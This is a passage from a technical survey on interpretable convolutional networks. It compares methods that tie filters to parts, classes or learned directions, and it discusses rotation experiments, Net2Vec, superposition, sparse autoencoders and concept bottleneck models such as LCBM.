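where $j$ is a position in the map. A filter with a single sharp peak scores about 0. One that fires equally on a beak in row 4, column 9 and on a foot in row 12, column 8 scores about 4, because each is four cells from the midpoint. This favours compact areas without requiring a diamond.

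The third penalty adds up the size of each group's weights, which tends to shrink unneeded groups towards zero. None of the three penalties uses class labels, so these concepts are unsupervised in a stricter sense than the interpretable CNN's, although the networks still learned to classify.

Varshneya and colleagues counted the concepts in the Broden collection that had at least one matching filter, using the lenient threshold from *Network Dissection*. For AlexNet trained on photographs of scenes, the total across all five layers rose from 130 to 185. The third penalty alone raised it to 173, so most of the gain did not come from the penalties on where filters activate. On ImageNet the improvement was much smaller, from 136 to 141 for AlexNet and from 259 to 266 for VGG-16.

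They write that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in each case, but by their own figures it fell by 1.2 points for both ImageNet networks. They did not compare their filters with the interpretable CNN's. The count also rises when a network represents more concepts, whether or not each filter represents only one.

### Tying filters to classes

A different group of methods gives up on parts and asks each filter to respond to only one class or a few. Liang and colleagues did this with their table of class-filter numbers, or gates, written $G$ here. The full objective is

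$$\text{CE}(y, \tilde y) + \lambda_1\, \text{CE}(y, \tilde y^{G}) + \lambda_2\, d(\lVert G \rVert_1, g)$$

where CE is the ordinary classification loss, $\tilde y$ is the network's prediction and $\tilde y^{G}$ is its prediction with the gates in place. The last term applies only when the entries of $G$ add up to more than a limit $g$. Each filter must have a gate of 1 for at least one class, so a low limit leaves little room for other classes. On CIFAR-10, the limit equalled the number of filters, and each filter ended up with essentially one class.

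Mutual information has no role in this training, but Liang and colleagues use it to evaluate the result:

$$\text{MIS} = \operatorname{mean}_k \max_c \; I\big(a_k;\, \mathbf{1}_{y=c}\big)$$

Here $a_k$ is filter $k$'s average activation on an image, and $\mathbf{1}_{y=c}$ records whether the image belongs to class $c$. On CIFAR-10, the score rose from 0.112 without the gates to 0.160 with them. With ten equally common classes, the score can be at most 0.325 nats, the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability one in ten.

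This score measures something quite different from the filter loss, because averaging removes all information about position. A filter that fires on both the heads and the legs of cats can reach the maximum score. So can a filter that fires on everything except cats, since mutual information doesn't distinguish presence from absence.

Another test by Liang and colleagues shows more directly that their network depends on its class-specific filters. After they removed the filters tied to aeroplanes, the network could no longer recognise aeroplanes. An ordinary network still recognised them after losing the 10% of filters that aeroplanes activated most.

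In *PICNN*, Wengang Guo, Jiayi Yang and colleagues replaced the gates with probabilities. If the class is $y$, filter $i$ stays on with probability $p_{y,i}$. The classifier makes one prediction from all the feature maps and another from only those that stay on, and training minimises

$$L = H(y, y_1) + \lambda\, H(y, y_2)$$

where $H$ is the classification loss and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two predictions. Switching a filter on or off is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so the algorithm passes the gradient directly to $p_{y,i}$ as though the switch were a continuous value.

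When Guo and colleagues used the true label to choose the filters, the second loss quickly dropped to zero because the pattern of active filters revealed the label. They solved this by sampling the class from the network's first prediction.

With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 95.1% with all filters, 94.8% with only those for the chosen class and 33.3% with only the others. For an ordinary network with randomly assigned filters, the figures were 95.2%, 58.8% and 95.0%. The 94.8% may be inflated because the first prediction helps select the filters. The mutual-information score also rose, from 0.191 to 0.243.

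Guo and colleagues also retested two of the earlier methods with ResNet-18. The gated network reached only 83.0% on CIFAR-10, although Liang and colleagues had found a slight gain with the smaller ResNet20. Liang's gates use the true label during training, so the same leak could explain the low accuracy, but nobody has tested this. The compositional CNN reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10. On six animals from VOC Part, it reached 75.4%, compared with 78.2% for the ordinary network. Its mutual-information scores were also lower than the ordinary network's, which would be expected if some of its filters respond to backgrounds that many classes share.

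PICNN has difficulty with many classes, as the gates did on ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.4% with 100 classes and from 61.9% to 55.5% with 200.

During training, *Interpretable Neural Network Decoupling* (2019) selects a set of filters for each image and maximises a lower bound on the mutual information between this selection and an attribute of the image. Of these objectives, this one is closest to the survey's phrase about information between the image and the filter activations, but in practice the attribute is the class label.

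The table sets these methods beside the interpretable CNN. "Labels" refers to what each method's added objective uses, apart from ordinary classification.

| Method | Unit | Objective | Labels | Assumed shape | Networks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable CNN | one filter, one part | information between maps and templates | class | diamond | AlexNet, three VGGs |
| Explainer | one filter, one part | same, plus reconstruction | class, to choose templates | diamond for parts, none for the rest | AlexNet, three VGGs |
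| Decision tree | one filter, one part | same, then merging of explanations | class, plus part names afterwards | diamond | AlexNet, three VGGs |
| Compositional CNN | group, one part or region | correlation within groups | none for one animal, class for several | none | two VGGs, two ResNets, two DenseNets |
| Concept groups | group, any concept | overlap, compactness, few groups | none | compact area | AlexNet, VGG-16 |
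| Class-specific filters | one filter, one or a few classes | classification through gates | class | none | AlexNet, three ResNets |
| PICNN | group, one class | classification with selected filters | class | none | nine CNNs, one vision transformer |

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Tying filters to classes remains popular. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) assigns every filter in every learned layer to a class before training, with an equal number per class. Liang and colleagues wanted to avoid this rigid arrangement because it can't give a difficult class more filters or let similar classes share them. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) instead constrains the architecture so that the feature maps at every depth show which areas of the image support a class.

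*CCAR* (2026) shows why a class-specific unit need not represent a single part. It gives each class its own set of neurons. The vehicle neurons respond to features such as wheels or metallic textures and stay inactive on animals. But a neuron can still respond to several attributes of its class, so a bird neuron could respond to both head and feet, a combination the filter loss is designed to prevent.

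Other recent work edits a network after training. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) makes two copies of a filter that serves two classes. From one copy, it removes the incoming connections that matter for the second class, and from the other, those that matter for the first. Connections that matter for neither class would now count twice, so the method makes a third copy with only these connections and subtracts its output from the sum of the other two. This recovers the original filter's activation. The method needs no new training loss.

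*EPIC* (2025) avoids the explainer's loss of accuracy in a similar way. It learns a matrix that mixes a trained network's final feature maps into more interpretable ones, then applies the inverse matrix in the classification layer so the network's outputs don't change. *InfoDisent* (2024) also mixes the feature maps of a frozen network, but it replaces the layers that turn them into class scores. *SIDE* (2025) builds on *InfoDisent*.

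Researchers have also continued to look for parts in ordinary filters. *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025) found that many filters learned only noise, and that even filters with one apparent pattern were inconsistent when weaker activations were included. It therefore keeps only the filters with the highest activations for each image.

Some methods no longer use filters as concepts. The 2025 paper *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-Parametric Part Prototype Learning* finds parts for each class by clustering features from large pretrained vision models, much as Wang and colleagues clustered activation vectors ten years earlier. De Santis and colleagues' model represents each concept as a random variable that is either on or off. Participants in their user study found its concepts more intuitive than those of earlier unsupervised models.

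## Is a single filter the right unit for a concept?

Zhang and colleagues built the interpretable CNN on the assumption that one filter should represent one concept. Studies of ordinary networks only partly support this. Single filters usually match human concepts better than random mixtures of filters do, but a mixture fitted to a concept usually matches it better than any single filter.

At one position in a layer with $d$ filters, the activations form a vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, and each filter is one axis of a $d$-dimensional space. A mixture that gives filter $k$ the weight $w_k$ is another direction in this space, with the activation

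$$w \cdot x = \sum_k w_k x_k$$

The dispute is about whether concepts lie along the filter axes or along other directions.

### Rotating the filter axes

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of high-layer filters were as meaningful as single filters. If so, single filters would have no special status as units of meaning. David Bau and colleagues tested this in *Network Dissection*, using the 256 filters in the top convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They replaced each vector $x$ of filter outputs with $Qx$, where $Q$ is a random rotation.

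Suppose there are only two filters, one for beaks ($x_1$) and one for feet ($x_2$). A rotation by 45 degrees turns them into

$$x_1' = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2' = \frac{x_2 - x_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

After the rotation, the first new unit responds to both beaks and feet. The next layer can undo the rotation, so no information is lost and the network can classify exactly as well as before. But in AlexNet, the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused a smaller drop.

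Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet and retrained the upper ones, reaching 51.9% accuracy with the original axes and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

This is strong evidence that the filter axes are special, at least in AlexNet. A plausible reason is that ReLU acts on each filter separately, so the network treats the axes differently from other directions. The conflict with Szegedy's result may come from a difference in how the directions were checked. One random mixture looked like a consistent head detector in the images that activated it most, but across the whole collection it matched labelled heads less well than a single filter did.

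Random mixtures are weak competition, though. The experiment leaves open whether carefully chosen directions would do better than the filters.

### Fitting a mixture to each concept

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the best direction for each concept. They used the Broden collection, which has outlines for 682 of the concepts they tested and image-level labels for all 1,189. For each concept with outlines, they first found the single filter whose active region overlapped it best. They then fitted a weight for every filter in the layer and predicted the concept's outline from

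$$M(x;w) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}\big(A_k(x) > T_k\big)\Big)$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is filter $k$'s feature map for image $x$, $T_k$ is its 0.5% threshold from *Network Dissection*, and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. In a second task, they used each filter's average activation to predict only whether an image contained the concept. They chose filters and fitted weights on one set of images and compared the results on another.

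In AlexNet's top convolutional layer, the mixture did at least as well as the best filter for 75.7% of concepts in outlining and 88.1% in classification. In the first layer, the figures were 91.6% and 87.8%.

These percentages are not very surprising, because a single filter is a mixture with one nonzero weight, so a fitted mixture should rarely do worse unless there is too little data. Fong and Vedaldi found that the exceptions were mostly concepts with few training examples or very small objects. The size of the improvement is more informative. Mixtures improved results two- to fourfold in networks trained with class labels and five- to sixfold in networks trained without them.

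A mixture needs only some of the layer's filters. Performance at outlining peaked with about eight filters for object parts and 16 for whole objects. For classification, most kinds of concept needed no more than about 50.

Fong and Vedaldi also found that one filter often serves many concepts. For outlining, about 15% of first-layer filters were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts. Some sharing was inevitable, because there were more than ten concepts for every filter in that layer. A shared filter is also not always a mixed one. One top-layer filter responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person might well call a single concept.

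The two experiments are compatible because Bau and colleagues compared the filter axes with random directions, while Fong and Vedaldi compared them with directions fitted to labelled examples. In the top layer, how well a single filter matched a concept correlated significantly with its weight in the mixture for 82% of concepts. In the experiments described earlier, people also recognised combinations of filters more easily than single ones, which is consistent with these results.

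### More concepts than filters

A layer may have to mix concepts because it has too few filters. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has filters by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. With two filters, for example, beaks could activate the first, feet the second, and wings both equally. Neither filter would then have a single meaning, but the layer could still distinguish the three concepts as long as beaks and feet rarely appear at the same position.

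If superposition is common, no rotation can separate all the concepts, because a rotation has only as many axes as there are filters. *ESSI* (2026) treats readable units, such as the edge detectors in InceptionV1's early layers, as lucky exceptions. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes weighted combinations as the standard way to represent concepts and says single units may be too simple.

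### Finding directions without labels

Net2Vec needs labelled concepts. Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept*, searched for a better rotation of the axes without labels. They reasoned that one patch of a photograph usually shows only one of several mutually exclusive things, such as a car, a plane or the sky, so with good axes only a few units should be active at each position.

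For position $p$ and direction $w_i$, the method calculates how confidently the direction's concept is present:

$$y_{p,i} = \sigma\Big(\frac{w_i \cdot x_p - b_i}{M_i}\Big), \qquad q_{p,i} = \frac{y_{p,i}}{\sum_j y_{p,j}}$$

where $b_i$ is a threshold and a larger $M_i$ makes the change from absent to present more gradual. The main loss is the entropy of $q$ at each position, which is low when one direction dominates. Three other losses require the dominant direction to be strongly active, prevent directions from never being active, and favour a large $M_i$, which puts a wide margin between clear absence and clear presence. All directions stay at right angles to each other, and the original network doesn't change.

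Doumanoglou and colleagues used Broden's labels afterwards to name each direction by its best-matching concept. Their first score counts the directions whose overlap with a concept exceeds a threshold and averages that count over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which equals the sum of the directions' overlap scores. The new directions scored higher than the original filters in all four networks tested.

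Some of that gain may come from the thresholds, since the method learned its own while the filters kept the standard 0.5% rule. The first score also rises when several directions represent the same concept. A second score, which counts each concept only once, improved clearly for ResNet-18 but hardly changed for VGG-16. Directions fitted with labels covered many more distinct concepts in both networks.

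Matrix factorisation drops the requirement of one direction per filter. Take 100 bird photographs and a layer with 512 filters and 14 × 14 feature maps. Stacking the vectors from every position gives a table $Z$ with 19,600 rows and 512 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates it as

$$Z \approx H^\top U$$

With ten concepts, $U$ contains ten directions of 512 numbers each, and $H$ records how much of each concept is present at each position. Neither has negative entries, so concepts can only add to one another. The clusters of activation vectors that Wang and colleagues found in 2015 are a special case in which each position belongs to exactly one concept.

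### What completeness guarantees

How can we tell whether the discovered concepts capture what the network uses? Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, give a partial answer. They describe concept discovery as an encoder that turns a layer's activations into concepts and a decoder that turns the concepts back into activations. They then prove that

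$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g \cdot \text{RE}$$

The reconstruction error, RE, is the typical difference between the original and the decoded activations. The fidelity error, FE, is how much the network's output changes when the later layers receive the decoded activations instead of the original ones. The model completeness error, MCE, is the smallest output error that any function of the concepts could achieve. $L_g$ is an upper limit on how much the later layers can amplify a difference in their input.

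The result holds because the best way to predict the output from the concepts is at least as good as passing the decoded activations through the original later layers, which amplify the reconstruction error by at most a factor of $L_g$.

Kůr and colleagues also show that when the decoder and the remaining layers are linear up to a constant, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the output for the decoded activations. A bird score of 8 might then consist of a baseline of 1, plus 4 from beaks and 3 from wings. The difference between this score and the original network's score is the fidelity error.

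In tests on ResNet-50, the actual fidelity error was between a tenth and a quarter of the guaranteed maximum, because most reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the output. The guarantee is therefore loose but usable for linear decoders. For a nonlinear decoder, the guaranteed maximum for the error in the contributions was hundreds or thousands of times too high.

Kůr and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that the concepts mean anything to people. For example, we can undo a random rotation exactly, so its reconstruction error is zero and its 256 "concepts" are complete. Yet in the rotation experiment, Bau and colleagues found that it removed 80% of the recognisable concepts.

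### Sparse autoencoders for images

A sparse autoencoder can have many more directions than the layer has filters, which makes it the natural response to superposition. It computes

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

and training minimises the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. Some versions simply keep the $k$ largest entries. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, used 16,384 features for a ResNet-18, with 16 active at a time. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), some sparse autoencoders have over 100,000 features, far too many for people to name by hand.

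In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared sparse autoencoder features from two large vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with concepts that people had labelled, including attributes of the Caltech birds. For each attribute, they first found the best single feature. They then built a group by adding, one at a time, the feature that best matched the images not yet covered, until the match stopped improving. They counted the group as active if any feature in it was active.

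Groups of features consistently matched attributes better than single features did. One reason is feature splitting, where the autoencoder divides a concept among several specialised features. A general feature can also fail to respond in cases that a more specialised one covers, and concepts that often occur together can merge into one feature. So sparse autoencoders don't guarantee one unit per concept either.

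A feature can also match a label by coincidence. For instance, if birds with striped bellies are often photographed on branches, a feature that detects branches may match the label "striped belly". Klotz and colleagues therefore made pairs of synthetic bird images that differ in a single attribute, such as a solid or a striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected. Features from larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably to these changes, so medium-sized autoencoders offered the best compromise.

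Chiaburu and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive on whether sparse autoencoder features are easier to interpret than the original units. Some studies find an advantage, while others find the features unstable. They also note that a sparse set of nearly perpendicular directions may not match human concepts, since training doesn't directly reward a match.

### Giving each concept more than one number

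De Santis and colleagues argue that the problem is that a single unit can carry too little information. Most earlier models that learn concepts without labels represent each concept by a single activation, so a model with few concepts loses accuracy. Their own model, LCBM, gives each concept an on-or-off value and an embedding, which is a vector of 128 numbers.

An already trained network, which stays fixed, first processes the photograph. A small network for each concept $j$ then produces an embedding $c_j$, and the model compares this with a learned prototype $t_j$:

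$$\pi_j = \sigma(c_j \cdot t_j), \qquad \hat c_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\pi_j), \qquad \text{score}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}(c_j)\,\hat c_j$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the probability that the concept is present, $\hat c_j$ is 1 or 0 accordingly, and $w_{ij}(c_j)$ is the concept's weight for class $i$. Another small network calculates this weight from the embedding. If the concept is "wing", the embedding might also encode its colour, so an orange wing can count towards a different species than a brown one.

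Training rewards the model for predicting the class and for reconstructing the photograph from the active concepts. A third term controls how often each concept is on. With a target of 20%, this term pushes each concept to be on in about a fifth of the photographs in a batch. Applying the target to each photograph separately would instead push the model towards giving each concept a 20% probability in every photograph.

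The table shows accuracy in percent, with ResNet-18 as the fixed network. The competing methods include models that learn concepts without labels and LF-CBM, which gets concept names from a language model. The last column shows the accuracy of an ordinary network trained directly on the classes.

| Images | Concepts | Best rival | LCBM | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 78.68 | 81.33 | 81.50 |
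| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 50.81 | 57.92 | 59.51 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 30 | 43.07 | 57.79 | 57.61 |
| Skin lesions | 14 | 81.78 | 81.82 | 82.17 |
| Caltech birds | 112 | 58.79 | 60.52 | 67.96 |

De Santis and colleagues write that the performance loss compared with the ordinary network is always below 1–2%, but on the Caltech birds dataset it is 7.4 percentage points. With a vision transformer as the fixed network, that gap shrinks to 0.6 points. The advantage over competing methods is largest with many classes and few concepts.

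To measure alignment with known concepts, they paired each learned concept with a labelled one and calculated the F1 score, which is 1 if the two are present in exactly the same images. LCBM scored 0.55 on the Caltech birds and 0.60 on CIFAR-100, while the best other method scored 0.45 on both. On skin lesions, LCBM tied with LF-CBM at 0.58. Its highest score was 0.88, on classifying handwritten digits as even or odd, where the ten learned concepts corresponded to the ten digits.

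In the user study, 72 participants each answered 18 questions. They picked out the one image among five that didn't belong, chose an image to complete a set, and named the concept that a set of images shared. Half of the questions were about LCBM and half about BotCL, an earlier model that learns concepts without labels. Accuracy with LCBM was up to 25% higher at picking out the image that didn't belong and up to 64% higher at completing the set, and participants chose more similar names for its concepts.

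These are the largest differences, not averages, and the study tested no other alternative. It also drew its pictures from those that activated each concept most, a weakness it shares with many tests of single filters. Some concepts involved the background, such as animals against a light background, which people can recognise but might not want in an explanation.

The embeddings also make the explanations harder to check. Knowing that "wing" is on doesn't tell us its effect on the class score, because the weight also depends on 128 unnamed numbers. Accuracy rose with the size of the embedding before levelling off, so the classifier evidently uses this extra information. A filter in the interpretable CNN also provides more than one number, but each of the 196 entries in its feature map has a clear meaning because it corresponds to a position in the image. De Santis and colleagues did not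 test the interpretable CNN.

### Making the axes meaningful

Most of the evidence against single filters comes from networks that were not trained to have readable filters. A search for directions analyzes such a network without retraining it. Doumanoglou and colleagues say their method reveals how far sparse, readable activity is already present in an ordinary network, whereas Zhang and colleagues and others enforce it during training.

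Training with the filter loss could make a difference because the loss is computed for each filter separately, so rotating the filters changes it. Classification alone does little to align individual filters with single concepts, since the later layers can undo any rotation. If we mix a clean beak filter with a clean foot filter, as in the earlier example, the first new unit has two distant peaks in every photograph that shows both parts. The loss penalises this, even though no information has been lost.

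Other changes to training also affect how well filters match concepts. *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) trained a ResNet-34 to have less redundant filters, and more of them matched distinct concepts in every layer tested. In AlexNet, batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, slightly raised accuracy but greatly reduced the number of concepts with a matching filter. Zhou, Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its axes more easily.

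This reply would be stronger with a direct test on an interpretable CNN. If the filter loss aligns concepts with the axes, then compared with an ordinary network, random rotations should remove more detectors, and fitted mixtures of filters should outperform the best single filter by a smaller margin. Zhang and colleagues reported neither experiment.

Training also can't remove the limit on how many concepts fit into a layer. The names that Zhang and colleagues gave their filters cover 11 parts, so six animals would need at most 66 separate part detectors, which fit easily in a layer of 512 filters. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, even one unshared part per class would take more filters than the layer has. The network would have to share filters between classes, leave some parts out, or go back to mixing several concepts in one filter.
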